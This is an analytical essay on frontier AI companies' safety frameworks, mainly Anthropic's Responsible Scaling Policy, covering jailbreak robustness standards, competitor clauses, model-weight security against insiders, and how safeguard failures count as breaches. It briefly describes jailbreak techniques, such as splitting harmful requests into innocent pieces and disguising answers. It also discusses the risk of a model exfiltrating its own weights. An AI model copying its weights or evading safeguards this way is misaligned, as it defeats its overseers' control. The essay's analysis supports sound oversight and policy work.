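The word "initial" could refer to any of these versions. It probably refers to the one Anthropic switched on in May 2025, because the policy links to the company's announcement of its ASL-3 protections from that month.

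Even with the version settled, it would be hard to show that a newer system is at least as robust, because universal jailbreaks are rare in tests. If testers find one per 3,700 hours on average, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is *e*^(−3000/3700), or about 44%, so the bug bounty and the demonstration could easily have given different results for equally robust systems. With a classifier half as robust, testers would find two in 3,700 hours on average, but they would find one or none about 41% of the time, so Anthropic could run the same demonstration on a much weaker system and see no difference.

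Automated tests are more precise. With 10,000 attempts and a success rate of 4.4%, the statistical margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points. But these tests use a particular collection of attacks, and attackers change their methods.

### When the yardstick is an old safeguard

A standard based on an earlier safeguard can be applied without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Anthropic can instead run the old and new classifiers on the same attacks and compare the results. Such a standard also makes gradual weakening harder. If each version only had to be about as good as the one before, many small losses could add up, but a comparison with the first version would reveal them.

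The drawback is that the standard concerns the quality of a safeguard, whereas the risk also depends on what the safeguard protects and how often people attack it. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that get through, times the chance that one success leads to a catastrophe. The following figures are invented apart from the 4.4%:

| Situation | Attempts per year | Share that get through | Successes | Chance that a success leads to a catastrophe | Expected catastrophes per year |
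|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 4.4% | 440 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0044 |
| More capable model | 10,000 | 4.4% | 440 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.044 |
| More attacks | 100,000 | 4.4% | 4,400 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.044 |
| Both | 100,000 | 4.4% | 4,400 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.44 |

The classifiers block 95.6% of attempts in every row, but the risk rises from one catastrophe in about 227 years to one in just over two years. To return the risk to its original level, Anthropic would have to cut the share of attempts that get through from 4.4% to 0.044%. A more than tenfold increase in attempts is plausible, since attackers can also use AI agents to write and test jailbreaks.

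Railway engineers avoid this problem with a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new railway system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. A train that travels twice as fast with the same brakes needs about four times the distance to stop, so equally good brakes would not be enough. If Anthropic promised to keep overall risk no higher than in May 2025, it would have to improve its classifiers as its models became more capable.

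A standard based on the 2025 system also becomes easier to meet as attackers learn to defeat that system. In January 2026, Anthropic described a new generation of classifiers, designed partly to stop two methods that had worked against the old ones. In one, attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and have the model put them together. In the other, they get the model to disguise its answer. Suppose the original classifiers stop 10% of attacks of a new kind and the current ones stop 30%. The current system would be more robust, but it would still let 70% through.

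The limitation matters most in the second row of Anthropic's table, which covers models that could help a well-funded team develop a new kind of weapon. Anthropic recommends a higher standard here than in the first row because these attackers have more skill and money. In its own plan, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, and says it will identify the most worrying threats and share advice on them with policymakers. However, the plan does not require stronger classifiers for these more dangerous models.

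Anthropic may do more than the minimum, as "at least" allows, and it has kept improving its classifiers. But a promise matters most when a company would prefer to do less, and in that situation Anthropic would only have to match a system from 2025.

### How competitors can change the standard

Anthropic wrote in its first policy, in 2023, that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not justify accepting the same risk from its own. It made an exception only for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example, as Williams and Freund recount, was a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help stop it.

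The second version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, Anthropic would have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, with tighter conditions. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

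These clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what other models already pose. If terrorists can get a complete recipe for a weapon from a rival's unprotected model, a second source may make little difference to them. But every developer can use the same argument. If five equally unprotected models were on the market, each company could truthfully say that withdrawing its own would hardly reduce the danger, even though withdrawing all five would reduce it.

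OpenAI's clause limits this process. A company that follows it can never become the least protective developer, so two companies that follow it cannot drive each other's safeguards down. If a third company ignores the clause, the other two could still weaken their safeguards to just above its level, but they would have to do so publicly.

In version 3 of its policy, Anthropic turned the strong argument into a recommendation. An appendix sets out three scenarios in which the company promises more than its basic plan. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

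| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed while it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
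| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two promises cover situations in which Anthropic has no dangerous rivals, or only careful ones. Neither applies if even one competitor near the frontier is careless, or if Anthropic knows too little about a competitor. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have only a 41% chance of getting strong evidence about all four, even if all of them were safe.

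When the evidence about competitors is unclear, OpenAI keeps its safeguards, because it can lower them only after confirming that a competitor is behaving badly. Anthropic may go ahead in the same situation, since it must delay only if it has established that its competitors are far behind or behaving well. According to the appendix, Anthropic will in many cases lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. In April 2026, the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, which does not commit it to doing so.

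The third scenario can only raise Anthropic's standards. Williams and Freund welcome it because it supports a "race to the top", and hope other companies will copy it. It works best for safeguards that competitors describe in enough detail for Anthropic to judge their quality and cost.

Anthropic must also explain its use of marginal risk when it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies on the comparison with competitors to justify proceeding. Its Risk Report must then cover what it knows about competitors, how the comparison affected its assessment, and the benefits of proceeding. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These duties are more detailed than OpenAI's, but they do not include a promise to remain safer than anyone else.

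### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justified the new structure with an argument about collective action. Including the points that Karnofsky added, it goes roughly like this:

1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. At higher levels of capability, one company may be unable to put adequate safeguards in place without stopping or greatly slowing its work.
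3. If it stopped, some of its competitors would probably carry on with weaker safeguards.
4. The company would then lose its position at the frontier, and with it much of its ability to do safety research and influence policy.
5. The pause would be unlikely to persuade governments to stop everyone else.
6. A unilateral pause could therefore leave the world less safe, and a company should not commit itself to one in advance.

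The first premise is hard to dispute. To support the second, Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes its highest security level as "currently not possible". Karnofsky thought that within about two years Anthropic could reach capabilities that called for much stronger protections, and he saw no plausible way to have those protections ready without a pause that might last years.

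The third premise is a prediction. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky goes further and doubts that the race is a coordination problem. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, everyone would prefer joint restraint to a race, but nobody can trust the others to hold back. Karnofsky believes some companies close to the frontier would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, better promises between companies would not be enough, and only governments could impose restraint.

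Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real, but question the fifth premise. They argue that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have spurred others to act. They doubt that a Risk Report would provoke the same reaction if it called the risk unacceptable but justified deployment anyway.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic would probably reach the point of pausing long before it could prove the danger was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but neither those tests nor a long laboratory trial has shown the risk is high. A company that stopped work in that position might look alarmist and help its competitors raise money. Karnofsky still thinks a unilateral pause could be right in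 some circumstances, but he isn't confident that anyone could define them well enough to make a commitment.

Another objection is that Anthropic could have kept its old policy and used the exception when it needed to. It would then have had to announce that it was lowering its safeguards. Karnofsky thinks such an announcement would have caused little public concern and would have taught other companies that they could drop commitments as soon as those became inconvenient. He preferred to change the policy early and explain why. Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion because, with the exception in place, Anthropic would have had an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

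The early change damaged trust in Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but accepts that it was responsible for giving people the impression of a binding commitment to pause. Both can be right, because people can know that a company is able to revise a promise without knowing how likely it is to do so, and somebody who took a job at Anthropic because of the promise had reason to care about that likelihood.

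Williams and Freund also argue that if only collective action can keep the risk low, as Anthropic argues, the company should push harder for regulation. In March 2026 they thought the company was doing less than its own argument required. Anthropic has since made its position more public. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that by June it wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its October prospectus for investors as ruling out slowing down alone. He understood Anthropic to be willing to accept evaluators inside the company whatever its competitors do, with other measures depending on the whole industry.

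If its premises are accepted, the argument gives Anthropic a fairly good reason not to promise an unconditional pause when it lacks protections that no single company can provide. It gives much less reason to reduce the first row's strong argument to a recommendation. Anthropic reports that it put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, and defending a chatbot against people with basic training does not require competitors to cooperate.

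Anthropic says it gives no guarantee in that row because attackers keep adapting. But the company could still promise to act if its defences stopped working. For instance, it could promise to restrict the model's answers about biology whenever it could no longer make the strong argument. That would be much less drastic than stopping all development, and the company could still keep the promise if attackers adapted and triggered it.

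Williams and Freund suggest other promises that Anthropic could make alone, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for improving its safeguards. Anthropic calls those goals public targets rather than "hard commitments". Karnofsky expects the goals to work partly through embarrassment and performance reviews. He thinks people try harder to reach a difficult but achievable target than an impossible one, but acknowledges that it is an open question whether the goals will be as effective as the threat of a pause.

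### The threshold announcement of November 2026

Anthropic had to apply the fourth row of its table nine months after publishing it. The threshold for automated AI research covers the doubled pace of progress on which Anthropic and METR had disagreed. It also covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.

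The doubling refers to progress in AI, not to how much work the staff produce. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. That increase would not by itself meet the threshold, because eight times as much code does not necessarily mean twice as much progress.

Anthropic had also changed the definition. In February, it asked whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In July, it specified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic wanted to identify the start of a process in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. That aim is reasonable, but under the revised wording, AI could be doing a very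 large share of the research without the company reaching the threshold.

In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met.

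Anthropic relied partly on what it expected from future models, which the policy allows. This makes sense for a threshold of this kind, because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time the progress shows up in test results, but it also makes the finding hard to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic does not identify the future models in the filing, or say how much acceleration it expects from them and when. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

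Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's own plan calls for five things:

- "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers in the world
- an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical AI development and AI systems that search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- systematic assessments of Claude's alignment, including attempts to defeat the company's own auditing methods
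- internal red-teaming that finds potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes together
- Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside party

The fourth item also sets a standard by comparison with something that already exists, a group of outside testers. The testers are a better standard than the 2025 classifiers in one respect, because they can learn new attacks. But the comparison measures how well Anthropic finds weaknesses, so the company could meet the standard while finding more jailbreaks than it can fix.

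The table sets no dates for these measures and does not require Anthropic to complete them before further training. The policy requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports, but much of the rest also appears in the Roadmap as goals that Anthropic can revise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* expresses doubt that the commitments match the risks of powerful AI, especially for automated research.

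The policy recommends the stronger protections but does not require them. Under the recommendation, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that no users, even those backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It should argue the same for malicious insiders, and have controls that bind even its chief executive. It should also argue that its models do not have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

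Anthropic would have to meet this standard, or something like it, only in one of the first two competitor scenarios. The filing may not be enough for either to apply, since both require a highly capable model that exists or is close. The first also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own improvement, which is hard to reconcile with a clear lead. The second requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor could make its own argument for safety. Unless Anthropic has such evidence, its policy does not require it to delay anything.

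Declaring the threshold met would have had heavier consequences under the old policy. That policy's highest research threshold also concerned a dramatic acceleration, and Karnofsky believed that declaring it met would have required a unilateral pause or slowdown. Anthropic had complained that such consequences discouraged it from declaring thresholds met, although Karnofsky did not think it had made unreasonable decisions. The November filing gives the complaint some support, because Anthropic declared the new threshold met based on a forecast when it could have waited for a model that clearly crossed it. However, the filing was written for investors, and a company selling shares has other reasons to disclose such a risk. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

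## Which attackers the security standards must stop

A developer can patch a jailbreak within days, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. Safety frameworks therefore set a separate standard for adequate security, usually by listing the attackers a developer must be able to stop.

### Why the tests name attackers

A security standard that names the kinds of attacker it must stop gives security staff something to design for. A lone hacker will probably try phishing emails, while an intelligence service might recruit an employee or tamper with hardware before delivery. No developer could promise that nobody will ever steal its weights, since a government willing to spend a billion dollars and bribe the staff can probably steal from any company. Counting failed attempts is also a poor way to test security against theft. A program can send a chatbot thousands of jailbreaks in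 a day, but a serious attempt to steal weights may take a team several months, and the developer may never notice it.

Nuclear regulators have used this approach for decades. In the United States, they give power plant operators a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that the guards and barriers must be able to defeat. These include attackers helped by someone who works at the plant.

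For AI, the usual reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels by the attacker that each should probably stop:

| RAND level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
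| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state cyber forces on a standard operation | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

Attackers at each successive level have ten or a hundred times the budget of those at the level below, so a company can be well protected against attackers at one level and nearly defenceless against those at the next.

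### An engineer with standing access

Some versions of Anthropic's policy required the company to prevent an engineer with standing access to the systems that process a model's weights from stealing them, if the model could help people make biological weapons. Other versions did not.

In its first policy, Anthropic promised security that would make non-state attackers "unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and would stop states from stealing them "without significant expense". It counted hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies as non-state attackers, and left out about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state. The definition doesn't mention employees, but the list of security measures covered them. Insider threat programmes had to require multi-party controls, a security red team had to test for insider threats, and staff were to reach the weights through managed interfaces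 instead of downloading them. Because an employee acting alone is not a state, the policy required Anthropic to make such a theft unlikely to succeed. If a foreign government had recruited the employee, Anthropic only had to make the theft expensive.

Version 2 replaced this with a promise to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" and listed which attackers were in and out of scope. In Anthropic's March 2025 wording, those in scope were hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. State programmes that specifically target Anthropic were out of scope, as were the ten or so state-backed groups.

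The lists made the standard clearer but dropped the promise that a state targeting the company would face significant expense. Anthropic reasoned that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase such attackers' ability to do harm. This is plausible for a government that already has a weapons programme, but less convincing if that government might pass the weights to someone else or lose them.

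The standard was still plainly meant to stop an ordinary employee, such as an engineer, from stealing weights on her own initiative. A footnote promised controls that would "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", though the word "most" left some room for failure.

To show that it met the standard, Anthropic had to model the threats, put suitable controls in place, plan audits, and document how its partners would meet the same criteria. It expected to need roughly 5–10% of its employees in security or related work. The audits were expected to include independent checks of its risk assessment, sampling to see whether the controls worked, and attacks by well-known red-teamers, with the results reported to management. An outsider who knew how many security staff Anthropic had could easily check whether it met the staffing figure, but a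 company with plenty of security staff can still have its model weights stolen.

### The exclusion of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic released version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The only listed change was to exclude all "sophisticated" insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard must stop. Eight days later, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it launched Claude Opus 4.

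The definition of a "sophisticated" insider covers any insider who has standing access to the machines that handle the weights or can ask for temporary access. The word is misleading, because skill is not part of the definition. The engineer qualifies because of her job, even if her plan is clumsy, so version 2.2 did not require protection against her.

The policy still required robust controls against "basic" insiders, defined as those without persistent or time-limited access. An employee who has no access yet but could request it fits the definitions of both basic and sophisticated insiders, so the policy both includes and excludes that person.

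Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. At the biological weapons threshold, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. At the threshold for automating a junior researcher's work, which also required ASL-3 security, its main concern was AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which generally does not involve stealing weights.

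The first reason depends on how many employees have access to the weights and on what a thief does with them. If an engineer posts the weights online, anyone can use them, and nobody can patch the leak. Suppose 500 employees have access and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of stealing and publishing the weights, which makes the yearly chance of a leak about 5%. If the published model stays dangerous for three years, the expected exposure is 0.05 × 156 weeks, or about eight weeks per year. A universal jailbreak that appears once a year and lasts a week causes one week of exposure per year, so theft is the larger problem in this example. With 50 employees instead of 500, theft would account for less than a week, and Anthropic would be right.

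The figures are invented, and they probably overstate the danger in one respect, since running a very large model takes expensive hardware. But Anthropic's argument holds only if few people have access, and the policy doesn't give the number.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a similar objection soon after the launch. He pointed out that outsiders did not know what share of Anthropic's staff the exclusion covered, and thought it might be large. He also doubted a company could be well protected against organised criminals without the older standard, because criminals often hack an employee and use that person's access. And he objected to lowering a requirement at the last minute to meet it.

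The point about criminals is strong. Version 2.2 still requires Anthropic's defences to stop a gang that takes over the engineer's account. Defences that can do this should also stop much of what the engineer could do alone, so excluding her would have saved Anthropic little work. If the defences can't stop her, they may not stop the gang either. The cases differ, since she knows the systems and can talk a colleague into approving a request, while a gang logging in from abroad may set off an alarm. Even so, the exclusion makes the claim about criminals harder to believe without more evidence.

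Later critics asked whether the exclusion also covered people outside Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their own cloud services, and some of their staff may be able to access machines that process the weights. If those people count as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion is much wider than it looks; otherwise, Anthropic has to be highly protected against them. The policy defines the two kinds of insider but not "insider" itself. It also requires Anthropic to document how models on partners' systems will meet the security criteria.

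The timing matters because if Anthropic had failed the standard under version 2.1, it might have had to delete the weights, and it could not have trained models of comparable or greater capability until the security was in place. There is no public proof that Anthropic would have failed under the old wording. However, in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". If that was true in February 2026, it was very probably true nine months earlier.

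Anthropic's reason also changed. In May 2025, it said its models did not warrant protection against these insiders. In February, it said it could not yet provide that protection. Both may be true, but only the May reason is an argument that the standard was adequate.

### "Opportunistic theft" and RAND level 4

Version 3 has no fixed list of attackers for future models. At the first weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers take "precautions against opportunistic theft of model weights", such as central control of third-party applications and software updates. Anthropic does not promise to follow this or the version's other recommendations unconditionally.

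Anthropic does not define opportunistic theft, but version 2.2 used similar words. It described the ASL-2 standard, meant for models below the weapons threshold, as security that can probably stop "most opportunistic attackers". RAND's description of level 2 is also similar. Anthropic therefore seems to recommend to the industry roughly the protection that it used to consider sufficient only for less dangerous models.

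The recommendation also says, more broadly, that a developer should make a strong argument that theft of the weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Read strictly, this clause could cover the engineer, because the argument would fail if she published the weights. The recommendation's examples suggest that it does not cover her, since controlling software updates does little to stop an employee who already has access.

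Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "a number of noteworthy security controls". The February Risk Report excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections are meant to stop. The plan therefore doesn't require protection against the engineer, though it may well provide some.

The recommendations are much stricter at higher thresholds. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" (security level 4) for models that could help develop new biological weapons and for automated AI research. The exact level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. At the research threshold, companies and governments that had joined such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights.

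Anthropic also recommends protection against insiders at the AI research threshold, including "malicious employees" with the highest level of access. Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required at least an ASL-4 security standard, which Anthropic described as protection against theft by states. The newer wording, which Anthropic kept in July 2026, recommends protection against states at this threshold but no longer requires it.

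### OpenAI's practices and Google DeepMind's levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a set of security practices for models with High capability, but does not specify which attackers must be unable to steal the weights. These practices "are designed to protect against external and internal adversaries". OpenAI must model the threats, build several layers of defence, give employees only the access their jobs require, secure its software and suppliers, monitor its systems around the clock, and have outside auditors check its controls regularly.

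Several of these practices would make it harder for the engineer to steal the weights. OpenAI must log and review her access, and she must use multi-factor authentication on a managed device. But the framework says only that access to the weights "may require additional approvals", so it doesn't guarantee that a second person would have to approve her access.

Listing practices has an advantage over listing attackers because an auditor can find a violation before anybody steals anything. If an employee can reach the weights without multi-factor authentication, OpenAI has broken its promise. OpenAI also promises to publish periodic summaries of its audit findings, remediation efforts and key metrics, whereas Anthropic's version 2 required only plans to share findings with management. But OpenAI could follow every practice and still be an easy target for a skilled gang, since the list sets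 no minimum strength for the defences.

Google DeepMind uses the RAND levels directly. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, it recommended security generally aligned with level 2 for models that could significantly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommended level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and level 4 for those that could fully automate it. It presented these as minimum levels for the whole field, and noted that one company's security measures achieve much less if other developers do not adopt them.

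This makes Google DeepMind's standard easy to compare with others. Level 2 is meant to stop a single professional with a small budget, so at the weapons threshold Google DeepMind's standard is weaker than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which covers organised crime. Level 2 does not cover the engineer either, because RAND places insiders at level 3. The levels also come with lists of suggested controls, which an auditor could check, but the wording "generally aligned" lets Google DeepMind decide how many to omit.

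### What a successful theft would prove

None of the attacker-based standards promises that theft is impossible. They promise that it is unlikely, or that the company is highly protected, so a theft is evidence of a breach rather than proof of one. How strong the evidence is can be estimated with invented figures. Suppose outsiders think there is an 80% chance that a company meets its standard. If it does, attackers in scope succeed in 1% of years, and if it doesn't, in 20%. After a theft, the chance that the company was meeting its standard falls to

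0.8 × 0.01 / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 17%.

A year without a theft raises the chance that a company's claim is true only from 80% to about 83%, and by less if some thefts go unnoticed. This is weak support, but one confirmed theft by an attacker the standard is meant to stop would seriously weaken the claim.

The difficult part is confirming who the thief was. If the weights appeared online with no sign of who had taken them, Anthropic could argue that only a state could have got through its defences, which would put the theft out of scope. An outsider would find this hard to disprove, particularly because the details of the attack would be confidential. The engineer is an easier case, since investigators would presumably identify her from the logs:

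| Framework | Does it require protection against the engineer? | Would her theft show a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Yes, but only significant expense if she works for a state | It would be strong evidence of one |
| Anthropic 2.0 and 2.1 | Yes, unless she is a highly sophisticated agent of a state | It would be strong evidence, though the promise covers only "most" insider risk |
| Anthropic 2.2 | No | No |
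| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4, first weapons threshold | No, and the recommendation is unclear | No |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.4, automated research | Only as a recommendation | It would suggest that Anthropic fell short of its recommendation |
| OpenAI 2 | It requires practices that should hinder her | Only if investigators found that a practice was missing |
| Google DeepMind 2.0, weapons threshold | No | No |

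OpenAI's standard is the only one that does not depend on who the thief is. If an engineer stole from the company, on her own or for a state, investigators would ask whether she needed the access she had and whether anyone reviewed it.

### The security that companies report

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic. In its May 2025 report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls and said that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the 5% minimum of the range it had set.

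Under two-party control, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. If Anthropic applied these rules without exception, nobody would have standing access, and the engineer would need to deceive or recruit a colleague. But the same report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work still to do.

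The other control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is ten megabytes per second, copying them takes about 56 hours, which gives the security team time to notice. If the limit is one gigabyte per second, it takes 33 minutes. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size first would cut the 56 hours to 14. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it expected to eventually lower them enough to make stealing weights undetected very difficult. It also thought it might one day have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

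The public has so far learned little from outside audits about whether particular attackers would fail. Anthropic reported that auditors of its early ASL-3 design had made important suggestions, but did not describe them. It also holds security certifications that required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These are evidence that a company manages its security properly, but they do not certify that a ten-person criminal team with a million dollars could not steal the weights, which is closer to what the ASL-3 standard is meant to ensure.

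The February 2026 Risk Report states the limits of Anthropic's security more openly. Its security appendix describes a programme to protect the weights against "most non-state attackers" and lists ten notable controls, including hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and a block on software that Anthropic has not approved. The appendix gives no RAND level. The protection it describes seems closest to level 3 without the defence against insiders, but only someone who had tested the controls could say whether Anthropic reaches that.

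Anthropic has also begun to consider the model itself as a possible thief, although its list of attackers does not include it. The February report assesses the risk of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, and Anthropic's August report counts weight security among the measures that could block a misaligned model. An AI agent working on the systems that process the weights is in much the same position as the engineer. This weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for the May 2025 exclusion, that the dangers of automated research generally did not depend on theft.

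Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met its criterion for automated research, a judgment based partly on what it expected from future models. At that threshold, it recommends roughly level 4 security and protection against insiders with the highest access. In February, it had said its security could not handle the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

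## Whether a safeguard that fails still satisfies the commitment

A policy's wording determines whether an engineer's theft of model weights, or somebody getting past a deployment safeguard, would show that the developer had breached the policy.

### Three failures under each wording

Suppose a model has crossed its developer's biological weapons threshold, and one of three things happens:

- (a) Before launch, red-teamers spend 20 hours on the model and can then reliably get dangerous biological help from it.
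- (b) After launch, an outsider does the same, and the company closes the gap in three days.
- (c) The company removes a classifier it had named as one of its safeguards, and relies on vetting users instead.

The table gives the most natural reading of each wording and marks the ones that a careful reader could dispute.

| Policy | (a) Red-teamers succeed before launch | (b) An outsider succeeds, repair in three days | (c) Vetting replaces a classifier |
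|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | Forbids launch: experts must "fail to elicit" such help | Requires prompt repair, for example in "50% of the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur" | Forbids it unless other classifiers do the job, because the company must run classifiers to detect misuse (disputable) |
| Anthropic 2.0–2.2 | Forbids launch: attackers must be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" help (disputable) | Requires repair "promptly enough" to prevent a meaningful increase in attackers' ability | Judgment: vetting must give "equivalent levels of assurance" |
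| Anthropic 3.0–3.4 | Judgment: classifiers must be "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" (disputable) | Judgment: the company plans to maintain or improve its protections | Requires the company to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", and may forbid the removal (disputable) |
| OpenAI beta | Forbids launch: only models scoring "'medium' or below can be deployed" (disputable) | Requires repair or withdrawal, if "deployed" covers models already on sale (disputable) | Forbids it if the score rises above "medium" (disputable) |
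| OpenAI 2 | Judgment: "one or more" claims must address each threat | Requires OpenAI to "review the sufficiency of our safeguards" | Judgment: trust-based access can be the "one" claim |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, level 2 | Forbids launch if the safeguards miss the company's own target: "demonstrated to meet the target" | The release condition does not cover it | Judgment: the target may or may not depend on the classifier |
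| Google DeepMind 2.0–3.1 | Judgment: the company must find the safety case adequate | Judgment, for the same reason | Judgment, for the same reason |
| xAI (2025) | Allows launch if the model answers "less than 1 out of 20" restricted queries in xAI's own test (disputable) | The limit does not cover it | Allows it while the rate stays below the limit |

In case (a), the two 2023 policies come closest to giving a clear answer. The testers succeeded well within the dozens of hours Anthropic expected them to spend, so version 1.0 would have required the company to fix the model before launch. OpenAI's beta would have led to the same result if the help was enough for someone with basic training to make a known weapon. Under the beta, OpenAI had to consider the worst known case, so it would have had to fix the model even if a beginner would not find the jailbreak.

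Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy looks nearly as strict, because people who reliably get help from a model can "consistently elicit" it, but the criterion concerns attackers with realistic access and resources. If monitoring would close an attacker's account in the second hour, Anthropic could argue that nobody outside a test would reach the twentieth hour. The company could also launch with interim measures, such as blocking the model's answers on biology or passing those questions to a weaker model.

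No wording clearly requires withdrawal in case (b). Under Anthropic's first policy, three days would be fast enough if an attacker needed at least six days to cause harm. OpenAI promises to validate any reasonable evidence it finds that safeguards are "not working as expected" and to review whether they are sufficient. The clause does not mention repair, but a company that left the gap open could hardly keep claiming that the risk was sufficiently minimized.

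The answer also depends on when the three days begin. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret might use it for months before Anthropic learns of it and fixes it in three days. Those months would count against the company under version 2.0 of its policy but not under version 1.0.

Repeated failures are harder still to judge. If a new jailbreak appears every ten days and each takes three days to fix, every repair is prompt, but the model is open to attackers 30% of the time. Version 2.0 at least refers to how much the "overall system" helps an attacker, which would cover this total exposure.

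In case (c), OpenAI's current framework is the most permissive about the result but has a useful procedural rule. If the company significantly changes how it offers a model and the old Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies, it must do a new assessment. Removing a classifier that the report relied on would presumably qualify. Anthropic's version 3 may require only that the company disclose the change later.

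Classifiers and vetting would be difficult to compare under any of the policies, because they fail in different ways. A classifier that misses one request in 20 gives many attackers a few answers each. If vetting wrongly approves one person in 10,000, that person gets every answer for as long as the approval lasts.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4

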